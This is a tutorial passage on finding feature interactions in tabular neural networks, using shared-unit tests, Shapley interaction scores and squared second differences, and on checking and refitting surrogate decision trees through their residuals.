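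This method takes very little compute and detects pure interactions as easily as others. But a shared unit does not prove that features interact. With two-valued features, a network can compute $x_3+x_4$ as $\max(0,x_3+x_4+2)-2$. The unit never switches off, so the function is purely additive, but the pair still scores 1. The method can also miss interactions between features that the network first combines in a later layer, as in a parity network that combines its inputs in pairs. It is therefore best for deciding which pairs to test first.

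Shapley interaction scores are closer to second differences, but they are computed by hiding features instead of changing their values. For $x_1x_2$ with balanced features, the pair scores 1 when the features are equal and −1 when they differ. In a parity of three features, each pair scores ½ or −½. Positive and negative scores cancel when averaged over many inputs, so here too the analyst should average the squares.

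Shapley scores are useful for explaining one particular prediction, such as a refused loan. Computing them exactly is slow, because $n$ features have $2^n$ possible masks. With 20 features, that is about a million masks for each input, and each mask may require averaging over many substituted values. ProxySHAP estimates the scores much faster but can miss the interactions that the greedy search misses. SPEX avoids this risk. For a first check of a tabular network, squared second differences are simpler and show directly how much the output changes.

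### Checking a finished surrogate

The same test can check an existing surrogate tree $g$ if it is applied to the residual $r=f-g$, the part of the network's output that the tree fails to reproduce. The residual's second differences equal the network's second differences minus the tree's, so interactions that the tree already represents well mostly drop out.

Take the earlier surrogate for $10(x_1-0.5)(x_2-0.5)$ plus the sum of $x_3$ to $x_6$. It cuts once on each of the four added features and has an $R^2$ of 0.24.

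1. **Test the residuals.** Six features have 15 pairs, so 100 background points require 6,000 queries. With values of 0 and 1, the residual's second difference is 10 for $x_1$ and $x_2$ and zero for every other pair.
2. **Compare with the network.** The network's own second difference for $x_1$ and $x_2$ is also 10, so the tree has left out a real interaction.
3. **Refit.** Force the first cut to be on $x_1$, try several thresholds and let CART do the rest. The best threshold is 0.5. CART then cuts on $x_2$ at 0.5 by itself.
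4. **Measure fidelity on new inputs.** With unlimited queries, the new tree has an $R^2$ of 0.61, still with four levels and 16 leaves. If the reader accepts linear equations in the leaves, a single cut on $x_1$ gives 0.83.

The second step matters because a tree can also show interactions that the network doesn't have. In the earlier example of $2x_3+x_4$, CART may split on $x_4$ only when $x_3$ is high. The residual's second difference between 0 and 1 is then −0.5, but the network's is zero. The interaction in this case comes from the tree, and the analyst should tell readers that $x_4$ has the same effect everywhere.

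Refitting does not always help. For $5(x_1-0.5)(x_2-0.5)+5x_3$, the earlier three-level tree that cuts only on $x_3$ has an $R^2$ of 0.91. A three-level tree that cuts once on each feature includes the interaction, but its $R^2$ is only 0.74. An optimal-tree solver would also leave the interaction out, because three levels are too few to show it without losing more detail about $x_3$. Yet the interaction's second difference is 5, as large as the entire effect of $x_3$. The analyst can keep the more faithful tree and print a small table next to it, showing how much each of the four combinations of high and low $x_1$ and $x_2$ adds to or subtracts from the tree's predictions.
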